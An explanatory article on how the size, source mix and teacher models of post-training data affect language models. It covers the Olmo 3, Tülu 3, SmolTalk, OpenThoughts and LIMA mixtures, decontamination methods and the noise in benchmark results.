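# How the size and source diversity of training data affect the post-training of language models

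## Post-training data, and what "size" and "diversity" mean

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues documents. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions, reason and behave as its developers intend.

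Post-training used to be a fairly light finishing step. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 and will take 55% in late 2026. Post-training datasets are usually mixtures of prompts from several sources, such as forums, chat logs and synthetic generators, and a stronger model often writes the responses. Developers have to decide how large a mixture should be and how many sources it should draw on, but the literature on this is confusing, and some of the confusion is over what "size" and "diversity" mean.

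### What the stages train on

Most current recipes use some combination of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes all three in that order. Their records look different:

| Stage | Prompt | What the dataset holds besides the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | What is the capital of France? | A response to reproduce: "The capital of France is Paris." |
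| Preference training | Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. | A chosen response: "Air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long red ones." A rejected response: "Light hits the atmosphere and, well, physics." |
| RLVR | What is 17 × 24? | The reference answer, 408, and a program that checks the model's answer against it |

The preference record follows an example in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training.

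In SFT the model learns to reproduce the given response. For a reasoning model, that response includes a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step thinking written before the answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens. The model that wrote the response is called the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Preference training pushes the student towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this using the pairs, without a separate reward model.

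An RLVR dataset contains prompts but no responses. The student generates several attempts at each prompt, and a program scores them. For mathematics in *Olmo 3*, an attempt scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the student can't learn from the prompt, so *Olmo 3* drops the group. A prompt's usefulness in RLVR therefore depends on the student's current ability, much more than the usefulness of a fixed SFT example does.

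The stages also use different amounts of data. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the SFT set has about 2.27 million examples, the preference set has 200,000 pairs, and the RLVR set has about 105,000 prompts.

### The loss, for one example and for a mixture

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard SFT loss for one example:

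$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of those tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a token given what precedes it. A correct token to which the model already gives probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.5 adds about 0.69, so training is driven mostly by tokens the model does not yet predict well. The sum covers only the response. Training code normally masks the prompt, so the model is trained to generate responses, not prompts.

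Now take $k$ sources, $D_1, \dots, D_k$. The loss for the mixture is a weighted sum, in the form that *FastMix* (2026) uses:

$$L(\theta; \alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1$$

$L_i(\theta)$ is the average loss on source $D_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the training signal that this source gets. Teams often combine and shuffle their sources without choosing these weights, so the size of each source determines its weight.

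Dataset size can be measured in tokens or rows, and the two can give very different proportions for the same mixture. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) uses tokens, setting each source's weight to $N_i/N$, its tokens divided by all tokens, while other papers report rows. Suppose a mixture has 50,000 chat answers of 300 tokens each and 50,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each. The reasoning traces make up half of the rows but 97% of the tokens. If the training code averages the loss over tokens, they also get 97% of the weight in the loss.

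### Quantities that go by the name of size

"A dataset of 100,000 examples" leaves open how many different prompts there are, how many responses each prompt has, how long the responses are, and how many times the student will go through them. These three invented training runs all involve 100,000 examples, in the sense that the student processes an example 100,000 times:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
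|---|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 100,000 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Rows in the dataset | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| Tokens per response | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Response tokens in the dataset | 40 million | 800 million | 50 million |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A paper could describe runs A and B in identical words, even though A covers sixteen times as many questions as B, while B has twenty times as much text to imitate as A and includes sixteen ways of reaching each answer. Run C takes as much compute to train as B but repeats a single solution to each question.

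Run B is close to real practice. The largest source in Olmo 3's reasoning SFT set is a collection of 752,997 mathematics rows, which keeps 16 copies of each problem with different responses, so it has roughly 47,000 distinct problems. Repeating a source beyond its natural size like this is called upsampling. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who built the original collection, describe the practice in *OpenThoughts* as trading question diversity for answer diversity.

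Dataset size can grow much faster in tokens than in rows. According to Lambert's lecture, the SFT set of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, has about 300 million tokens, and Olmo 3's reasoning set, from about a year later, has about 20 billion. The number of rows grew from 0.94 million to 2.27 million. Rows therefore grew about 2.4-fold while tokens grew nearly 70-fold, because the average row went from some 320 tokens to almost 9,000. A plot of performance against "dataset size" across those two years should specify whether size means rows or tokens.

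The number of passes over the data (epochs) can matter more than the number of examples. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed training at 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied the number of different examples and how many times the model saw each one. Olmo3-7B, starting from its base checkpoint, averaged 39% on hard mathematics and science questions after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200 different examples.

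Part of that gap reflects how well the models learned to end their answers. The single-pass models finished only 24% of their answers before the length limit, against about 89% for models trained for 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The experimenters had tuned the learning rate on the single-pass set-up, so the comparison was not obviously biased against it. But because the models differed so much in finishing their answers, comparing many passes over a small dataset with a single pass over a large one is a poor test of whether more examples help.

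### Kinds of diversity

"Diversity" also has several meanings. Source diversity is the number of distinct origins in a mixture and how different they are from one another. It is separate from the range of tasks covered, since eight collections of competition mathematics all fall in one domain, while WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT, covers a wide range of tasks from a single source. Wording can vary independently of both. For example, a synthetic generator may cover fifty tasks using the same three sentence patterns. Some researchers compute diversity scores from the examples themselves, and these scores measure yet another property.

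Diversity also depends on which models wrote the responses. Olmo 3's reasoning SFT set lists sixteen prompt sources, covering chat, mathematics, code, safety, many languages and a few other areas, but two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the responses. Since the loss applies only to responses, a model trained on this mixture mostly learns to imitate those two. The prompt sources also differ in size, and two of the sixteen supply over half of the rows.

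Mixtures that look alike can differ in ways that a count of sources would miss. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) labelled every example in Tülu 3's SFT set and in SmolTalk, another open mixture of about a million rows. Single-turn exchanges made up 95% of the Tülu set, while 70% of SmolTalk consisted of longer conversations. Mathematics made up 36% of one and 23% of the other. When the same student (Llama-3.1-8B) was trained on each mixture with the same settings, the SmolTalk model scored about one point higher on the average of 14 benchmarks and four points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. These results can help a developer choose between the two datasets, but they don't show whether turns, topics, teachers or sources caused the difference in scores.

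### Why results conflict

If a team adds four sources to a mixture and the scores rise, the cause may be the greater variety, but the new sources may also be better than the old ones or have longer responses. Unless the team removed some of the old data, the student also trained for longer, which could explain the gain too.

The Olmo 3 mixing tests show how hard this is to avoid. The team started from a base set of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. All five additions raised the average score, from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3. Two other runs replaced the code portion of the base set with code from a different source, and both lowered the average. Extra training may therefore explain some of the gains. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because adding instruction-following data raised the score on IFEval, a test of exact compliance with instructions,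 from 35.7 to 70.4, far more than any other addition did.

Holding the number of rows fixed removes that problem but leaves others. Guha and colleagues ranked their question sources and built sets of 31,600 rows from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Adding sources brings in lower-ranked ones, so variety and average quality change together, a trade-off they point out.

Conversely, filtering for quality can unintentionally change the task mix. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the best-rated examples, the share of information-seeking prompts fell to 12%, from 25% in the Tülu sample and 20% in the SmolTalk sample. The Llama model trained on the filtered data scored lower on HumanEval than it had with either unfiltered sample. After they restored 3,000 examples from the reduced categories, its score rose from 48.76% to 51.22%. This is weak evidence that the changed task mix caused the drop, because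 HumanEval has only 164 problems and the gain amounts to four of them.

A good controlled comparison, or ablation, changes one ingredient and fixes the rest: the student, the number of rows, the teacher, the training settings and the benchmarks. *OpenThoughts* does this well, using the same student throughout and changing one step of the pipeline at a time. Its tables use the label "not compute-controlled" for a baseline that trained on twice as many rows. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that operate a computer, with 10,000 examples per run. But its best task filter kept the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses. Such tasks are probably harder, and they may well also produce longer training examples, so runs with the same number of rows may differ in their number of tokens.

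Benchmark scores are also noisy, partly because a model that samples its answers will score differently on a second attempt. The Olmo team evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A one-point gain on GPQA is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, though the same gain on MMLU is meaningful.

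The rest arises in training, and fewer papers measure it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or recipe that they had measured, after they had spent weeks building new datasets to explain smaller differences. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

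$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, their largest effect (6.3 points) would have needed about 11 runs per recipe, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. These exact figures should not travel far. Three runs are a thin basis for a standard deviation, and the low score came largely from one logic test and from answers that ignored the requested format. Still, most of the field trains each configuration once. Raoof and colleagues report standard errors, which is better than most, but from three re-runs of the evaluation, so a second training run could land outside them.

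Safety scores also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares groups of five models that differ only in seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, though the size of the increase varied. Single-run results are therefore generally credible when the effect is large and recurs across student models and benchmarks, but a two-point advantage for one data mixture over another is usually too small to rely on.

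### Three views

This evidence has led to three views of what matters most. The first is that pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and post-training mainly teaches format and style, so a small, carefully chosen set is enough. The second is that post-training builds real ability, and that many tasks from many sources, at scale, make a model better and more general. The third is that the prompts matter less than who answers them, and that much of the apparent effect of size or diversity comes from the teacher's responses. These views differ on whether scores keep rising after the first few thousand examples, whether more sources help when size is fixed, and whether new responses to old prompts help more than new prompts. They may also differ on what counts as success, since a mixture that raises mathematics scores can leave safety or the variety of a model's outputs unchanged, or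 make them worse.

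## How a mixture is assembled and enlarged

Anyone who builds a mixture takes a side in these disputes, at least implicitly, by choosing prompts and a teacher and deciding when to stop adding data. Dolci Think SFT, the mixture behind Olmo 3's reasoning models, is a good example because its developers published the row count of every source and explained most of their decisions. They collected prompts, obtained responses, filtered them, chose the proportions and then removed benchmark questions. Other open teams follow similar steps and often remove duplicates too.

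### Finding prompts

The Olmo team took most of its prompts from datasets that other groups had published. These are the counts in *Olmo 3* for the 7-billion-parameter model, which add up to 2,268,468 rows:

| Domain (share of rows) | Prompt source | Rows | Upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science (42.2%) | OpenThoughts3 mathematics | 752,997 | Yes |
| | SYNTHETIC-2, problems with verified answers | 104,569 | No |
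| | OpenThoughts3 science | 99,269 | Yes |
| Code (29.5%) | Python Algorithms, drawn from four older collections | 466,677 | Yes |
| | Nemotron post-training code, from NVIDIA | 113,777 | No |
| | OpenThoughts3 code | 88,900 | Yes |
| Chat and instruction following (19.8%) | Persona Precise IF, synthetic requests with checkable constraints | 223,123 | No |
| | Precise IF, older prompts with such constraints added | 135,792 | No |
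| | WildChat, real conversations with ChatGPT | 83,054 | No |
| | OpenAssistant, written by volunteers | 6,800 | No |
| Multilingual (4.3%) | Aya | 98,597 | No |
| Safety (4.0%) | WildJailbreak | 41,100 | No |
| | WildGuardMix | 38,315 | No |
| | CoCoNot, requests a model should decline or qualify | 10,227 | No |
| Other (0.2%) | TableGPT, tasks on tables | 4,981 | No |
| | Questions about Olmo itself | 290 | No |

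The four upsampled sources supply 62% of the rows but relatively few of the prompts. With up to 16 responses per prompt, their 1.4 million rows could come from as few as about 88,000 distinct prompts. The other twelve sources have about 860,000 rows. If few of their prompts repeat, chat and instruction following make up nearly half of the mixture's distinct prompts, though only a fifth of its rows. So Dolci is mainly a mathematics and code dataset by rows, and probably even more so by tokens, but not by distinct prompts.

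The count of sixteen also overstates how many independent sources there are. Three of them come from OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues' collection. All of OpenThoughts3's mathematics questions come from OpenMath-2-Math, a set written by a language model, so a third of Dolci's rows go back to one synthetic set of questions. Seven more sources (WildChat, OpenAssistant, Aya, TableGPT and the three safety sets) were part of Tülu 3 a year earlier. Open mixtures reuse much of each other's data, so two mixtures with different names may share many of their prompts.

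### Getting responses and filtering them

Published datasets usually include responses, but older ones rarely contain reasoning traces. The Olmo team kept existing responses only where they came with a full trace, as in OpenThoughts3 and SYNTHETIC-2, and regenerated most of the rest. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat, safety, multilingual and table prompts, and QwQ-32B answered the instruction-following prompts and Python problems. Some OpenThoughts3 traces had stopped at their original limit of about 16,000 tokens, so the team regenerated them with QwQ-32B at twice that limit and dropped those that were still incomplete. A student model trained on unfinished traces may learn to produce unfinished traces too.

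Where a program could check a response, the team used one. It kept Python solutions only if they passed test cases that GPT-4.1 had written, and it kept instruction-following responses only if they met the stated constraint. For everything else it relied on simple rules, which removed:

- examples with unclear or non-commercial licences
- unfinished or very repetitive traces
- responses that mention other AI developers or a knowledge cut-off date
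- traces with many Chinese characters, or with Chinese political values

The last two rules address side effects of using two Chinese models as teachers. Without these rules, a student could learn to introduce itself as DeepSeek. The rules missed some cases, so before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team filtered the data again to remove responses with the wrong identity and requests the model can't fulfil, such as generating a photo. This reduced WildChat from 83,054 rows to 76,209, and the whole mixture to 2,253,916.

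The team also classified prompts by topic and cut back image requests and bare greetings from WildChat. The evidence for this step is weak, because the team gave no scores and only reported their judgment that the model behaved better on an internal set of test questions they had written by hand.

OpenThoughts3 also filters questions before a teacher answers them. This saves money, since some sources contain millions of questions and long reasoning traces are expensive to generate. For code, Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had GPT-4.1-mini give each question a short answer and kept the questions whose answers were longest. They also tried filtering the teacher's answers for correctness, but left that step out because it brought no clear gain.

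### Removing duplicates and benchmark questions

Large collections contain the same question many times, either word for word or nearly so. Exact matching finds identical copies, and a string-similarity score finds copies with small edits. A third method converts each prompt into a vector and measures the distance to its nearest neighbour, which can catch prompts that ask the same thing in different words. OpenThoughts3 uses exact matching for mathematics and science and leaves duplicates in the code questions.

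Removing duplicate questions before adding sixteen answers to each one lets the developer decide how often each question appears in the dataset. Otherwise a puzzle that three websites had copied would get 48 answers instead of 16.

Benchmark questions are a more serious problem, because a student that has trained on the test will score well without being any better. The Olmo team looked for 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. Let $G_8(t)$ be the set of 8-grams in a test question $t$, and $G_8(x)$ the set in a training example $x$. The overlap is

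$$o(t, x) = \frac{|G_8(t) \cap G_8(x)|}{|G_8(t)|}$$

and the team removed $x$ if the overlap with any test question was at least 0.5.

Suppose a test question has 27 tokens, and therefore 20 different 8-grams. If a training prompt copies the question but changes one number in the middle, 8 of the 8-grams contain that number. The other 12 still match, an overlap of 60%, and the prompt is removed. If the copy instead changes two numbers, the 9th and 18th tokens, only 4 of the 20 8-grams still match, and the prompt is kept.

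The Tülu 3 paper, whose tool the Olmo team used, describes the count a little differently. A test token matches if it lies inside any shared 8-gram, and more than half of the tokens must match. By that count, the copy with two changed numbers matches on 25 of 27 tokens and would be removed. Nominally the same rule, 8-grams with a threshold of 0.5, can therefore give opposite results depending on what is counted. Neither version would catch a full paraphrase or a translation.

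The rule can also remove too much. Unrelated problems often share stock phrases or strings of mathematical symbols, so the Olmo team ignored common phrases that have nothing to do with the task, and 8-grams made up mostly of single characters.

Training data overlaps with benchmarks often enough to affect results. Tülu 3 removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems, because it overlapped with the MATH benchmark, and its average scores fell slightly after the mixture was cleaned. Comparing a cleaned mixture with an uncleaned one therefore favours the uncleaned one.

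### Choosing proportions

The Olmo team used its mixing tests mainly to decide which datasets to include. Nearly every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture has some of each one the team tested. The tests give much less guidance on how much of each to use. Python Algorithms was one of the two replacement code sources that lowered the average, though it raised the score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, from 34.7 to 37.8. It still became the second-largest source in the final mixture, with 466,677 rows. That amount may have been a good choice, but a test with at most 100,000 rows and no upsampling can't show whether it was.

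Other teams have also relied on judgment. OpenThoughts3 has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. Guha and colleagues kept this ratio from their previous dataset because it had worked well. Tülu 3's developers looked for the best mixture for each skill, then combined these mixtures, added data where a skill lagged and cut back very large sources. Relying on judgment is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes the proportions in published mixtures weak evidence about which proportions are best.

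### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk

Two earlier mixtures of about a million examples show how much purpose affects composition. Tülu 3's developers wanted broad skills in medium-sized models, combined real user requests with specialised datasets, and filled the gaps with prompts from GPT-4o. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, built SmolTalk for a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, after finding existing instruction datasets too small or too low in quality. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label the examples in both:

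| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.94 million | 1.04 million |
| Single-turn | 95% | 30% |
| Multi-turn | 5% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Code | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |

The labels look reliable for the large categories, because adding up the row counts of Tülu 3's own sources gives 35.6% mathematics and 15.1% code. Besides small talk, SmolTalk has multi-turn mathematics and code, with follow-up questions and repeated revisions, while Tülu 3 has almost no multi-turn mathematics. SmolTalk's developers also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate three synthetic sets, for summarising, rewriting and following constraints, and added data for long documents and for calling external software.

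Compared with these two, Dolci looks specialised. Mathematics and code make up 67% of its rows, or 72% with science, up from 51% for mathematics and code in Tülu 3. Safety examples fell from about 12% of rows to 4%, mostly because the rest of the mixture grew. The number of safety rows fell from roughly 111,000 to 90,000.

### Ways to enlarge a dataset

The easiest way to enlarge a mixture is to sample more responses from the teacher model to the existing prompts. This works because sampling can produce different solutions to the same problem. OpenThoughts3 reached 1.2 million examples this way.

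Taking more prompts from the same source keeps the kind of prompt roughly the same, but it can require a very large source. To end up with 850,000 mathematics examples, Guha and colleagues had to raise the number of questions entering their filter from one million to three million. At 16 answers per question, 850,000 examples amount to about 53,000 questions, less than 2% of the three million. Small sources run out much sooner. One of the best task sources for Raoof and colleagues, a question-and-answer site about the Tezos blockchain, had only 997 different tasks.

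To get around this, they had a language model rewrite the Tezos tasks, for example by adding constraints or making them harder. This produced more than 21,000 unique prompts, a more than twentyfold increase, but most of the increase was in wording because the underlying problems were still the original 997. They then had the teacher attempt every prompt at least once and used the remaining attempts mostly on tasks to which GPT-5-nano, a small model, gave long responses.

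Persona prompting is a way to generate new training prompts. A model that receives the same request thousands of times, such as "create a coding problem", tends to return similar problems. Tülu 3 therefore paired the request with one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, to make each request different. It used the method for mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the results make up about 30% of Tülu 3's rows. The Olmo team repeated the method with a new set of personas to produce Dolci's 223,123 Persona Precise IF rows. The topics vary with the persona, but one model writes every prompt, so the prompts count as a single source.

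A chat model can even generate instructions without being asked for them. Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, with one marker opening the user's turn and another opening the assistant's. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user question. They then put that question into the full template, and the same model answered it. Repeating this produced four million instructions with responses, without seed questions or human writers. Building the two datasets took 206 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter model and 614 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

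It is not entirely clear why this works, since SFT normally masks the prompt. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the model keeps an implicit memory of the questions it saw in post-training. If they are right, the method partly recovers the prompt distribution of a dataset that Meta never published.

The method is easy to steer. A system prompt describing a mathematics tutor produces mathematics questions, and adding the user marker again after an answer produces a follow-up question. Many of SmolTalk's three-turn conversations come from Magpie-Ultra, a later dataset of this kind. Without such steering, more than half of the prompts from the 70-billion-parameter version were requests for information. Xu and colleagues support their claim of variety with a two-dimensional map on which their prompts cover the area of three older synthetic datasets, but this is weak evidence because such maps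 distort distances.

The remaining option, adding new sources, is the only one that increases source diversity. It also takes the most work, because sources differ greatly in quality and a developer can't easily tell which are good without training on them. Guha and colleagues tested 62 source and domain combinations one at a time, and Raoof and colleagues tested 95 ways of obtaining tasks.

### Two large sets of controlled experiments

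Those two projects provide much of the controlled evidence on size, sources and teachers.

For OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 ablations. For each, they generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose that size, the midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, because it was small enough to repeat but large enough to show differences. They scored each student by its unweighted average on eight benchmarks: three in mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), three in programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and LiveCodeBench) and two in science (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench). They held back four other tests until the end.

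The team tested the steps of the pipeline in order, separately for mathematics, code and science. It compared question sources, then ways of mixing them, question filters, duplicate removal together with the number of answers per question, answer filters, and finally teacher models. After each step, it kept the best option, or a nearly equal one that was easier to scale, for the next step. With five options at each of six steps, this approach would take 30 runs, while trying every combination would take 15,625.

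Building the dataset one step at a time leaves combinations of choices untested. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in the earlier steps, and the team switched to QwQ-32B only at the last step, so the rankings of sources and filters come from a teacher that the final dataset does not use. The student model's original developer had also already post-trained it, so the results show what new data adds to a finished chat model, which could differ from what it adds to a base model.

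OpenThoughts-Agent applies the same approach to agents that work at a computer's command line. Each training example is a task and a trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's commands and the computer's output. Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 ablations. In each, they trained Qwen3-8B for seven passes over 10,000 trajectories, and each run took 160 GPU-hours. The default teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. They tested the trained models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involve fixing real software bugs, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, which has 100 easier tasks in the same style as Terminal-Bench. With three attempts at each task, the standard errors are mostly between one and two points.

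To rank the options at a given step, they standardised the scores. If option $s$ scores $a_{s,b}$ on benchmark $b$, its overall score is

$$z_s = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{b=1}^{3} \frac{a_{s,b} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the options on that benchmark. Without this, SWE-Bench would dominate, because scores there vary much more than on Terminal-Bench. The choice affects the rankings. Questions from SuperUser, a forum for computer users, came second among the task sources with a raw average of 13.6, ahead of a set of synthetic bug reports with 15.7, because they did better on Terminal-Bench. And since $z_s$ depends on which other options took part, a score from one step is not comparable with a score from another.

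### What is public in 2026

Frontier developers disclose little about their post-training data, even when they release the weights. Raoof and colleagues point to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model whose technical paper has more than 50 pages on architecture and training but two paragraphs on the training data. The controlled evidence therefore comes almost entirely from open projects, mostly with student models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Leading laboratories have probably run larger experiments of the same kind, but outsiders don't know whether those results agree with the open ones.

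For some kinds of data, there may be little to disclose or share. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that pretraining benefited from luck, because people had already filled the web with documents for their own reasons. Post-training needs tasks, which few people write down in reusable form. For reinforcement learning, a task must include an environment that can be reset, tools, a statement of what someone wants, and a way to grade the result. Software comes closest to providing all of these, since programmers keep old versions of their code, written requests and automatic tests.

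Only a small share of proposed code changes can be turned into usable tasks. SWE-bench started from about 90,000 changes in 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had the necessary request and test, and about 80% of those would not run, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as flawed. OpenAI published 500 as verified, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

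This argument is strong for agents but weaker for the rest of post-training. A mathematics problem with a known answer hardly needs a simulated world, and the Olmo team found about 105,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning stage. SFT data is even more plentiful, as Dolci shows. The shortage Hall describes is mostly of realistic, gradable, multi-step tasks, which developers of agents now want most.

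Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, agrees that very little good reinforcement learning data is public, and adds that other new laboratories get around this by buying closed datasets from brokers. This is not independent evidence, since he works on the same open models, called Marin, and cites Hall's article for the point. But the project has published an unusually full record of its work. Its October 2026 release, a 67-billion-parameter model called Snowball, comes with the data, code and design decisions for more than 100 post-trained versions. The released model descends from 14 of these, through SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and model merging. Most of the versions got worse on at least some benchmarks along the way.

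## The view that a small curated set is enough

Some researchers think that most of the examples in mixtures like Dolci and Tülu 3 are unnecessary, because a pretrained model can already explain a recipe or solve an equation. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It says that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training, which the paper calls alignment, teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

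### LIMA

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens:

| Source | Examples | How they chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums | 400 | High-scoring questions whose top answer scored at least 10, half from science and technology forums |
| wikiHow, how-to articles | 200 | A random category, then a random article in it |
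| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | By hand, from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research collection | 50 | One random example from each of 50 writing tasks |
| Their own prompts and answers | 200 | Varied prompts, answered in a uniform tone |

LIMA also dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The prompts were varied, but the responses all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

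Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of 52,000 examples. This comparison is more useful because it uses the same base model, though the two datasets differ in quality as well as size.

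Zhou and colleagues also varied diversity, quality and quantity separately. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. To test diversity, they compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored clearly higher. When they removed the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data, the score fell by half a point. When they increased the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold, the score stayed flat.

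LIMA argues for diversity and disputes only the value of quantity by itself. Its diversity test doesn't fully isolate diversity, because the wikiHow answers in the main training set are also more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. Its quantity test took all the extra examples from one source, so it doesn't show whether 16 times as many examples from new sources would help.

A further experiment suggests that a few examples of a kind missing from the training set can help a lot. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The model was weaker on safety. With 13 safety examples in training, it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

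### Reasoning from a thousand examples

LIMA's evidence came from chat, where style matters a lot. Competition mathematics is a harder test. In early 2025, two teams reported strong results on it after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on 1,000 examples or fewer.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then cut this pool down:

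1. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They took 384 of these directly, from datasets they trusted.
2. Removing questions that either of two Qwen models could solve left 24,496.
3. They sorted these by subject, picked a subject at random, and drew a question from it, favouring long traces. They repeated this until they had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects.

They also trained the same student on the full pool and on other selections of 1,000:

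| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curated | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The full pool did about as well as the curated set. Its advantage on AIME was one problem out of 30, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points. But training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the curated set. This is good evidence that a curated set can come close to a pool 59 times its size with a small fraction of the GPU time, but not that the extra data does harm. The saving also applies only to training, because the team had to generate all 59,000 traces before choosing among them.

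In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the ability to reason was already present in the model and that fine-tuning "activates" it. Perhaps the best evidence for this is that the team's automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the curated answers correct. A model that improves this much from answers that are so often wrong is probably learning a way of working through problems more than any particular mathematics. They also point out that a DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples reached 72.6% on AIME, and leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that.

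The preference for long traces has held up less well. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a test with ten responses to each *s1* question. Training on the shortest responses gave scores a relative 2.8% higher than training on random ones, while training on the longest gave no gain. A long trace may therefore help identify a hard question without being a better answer to it.

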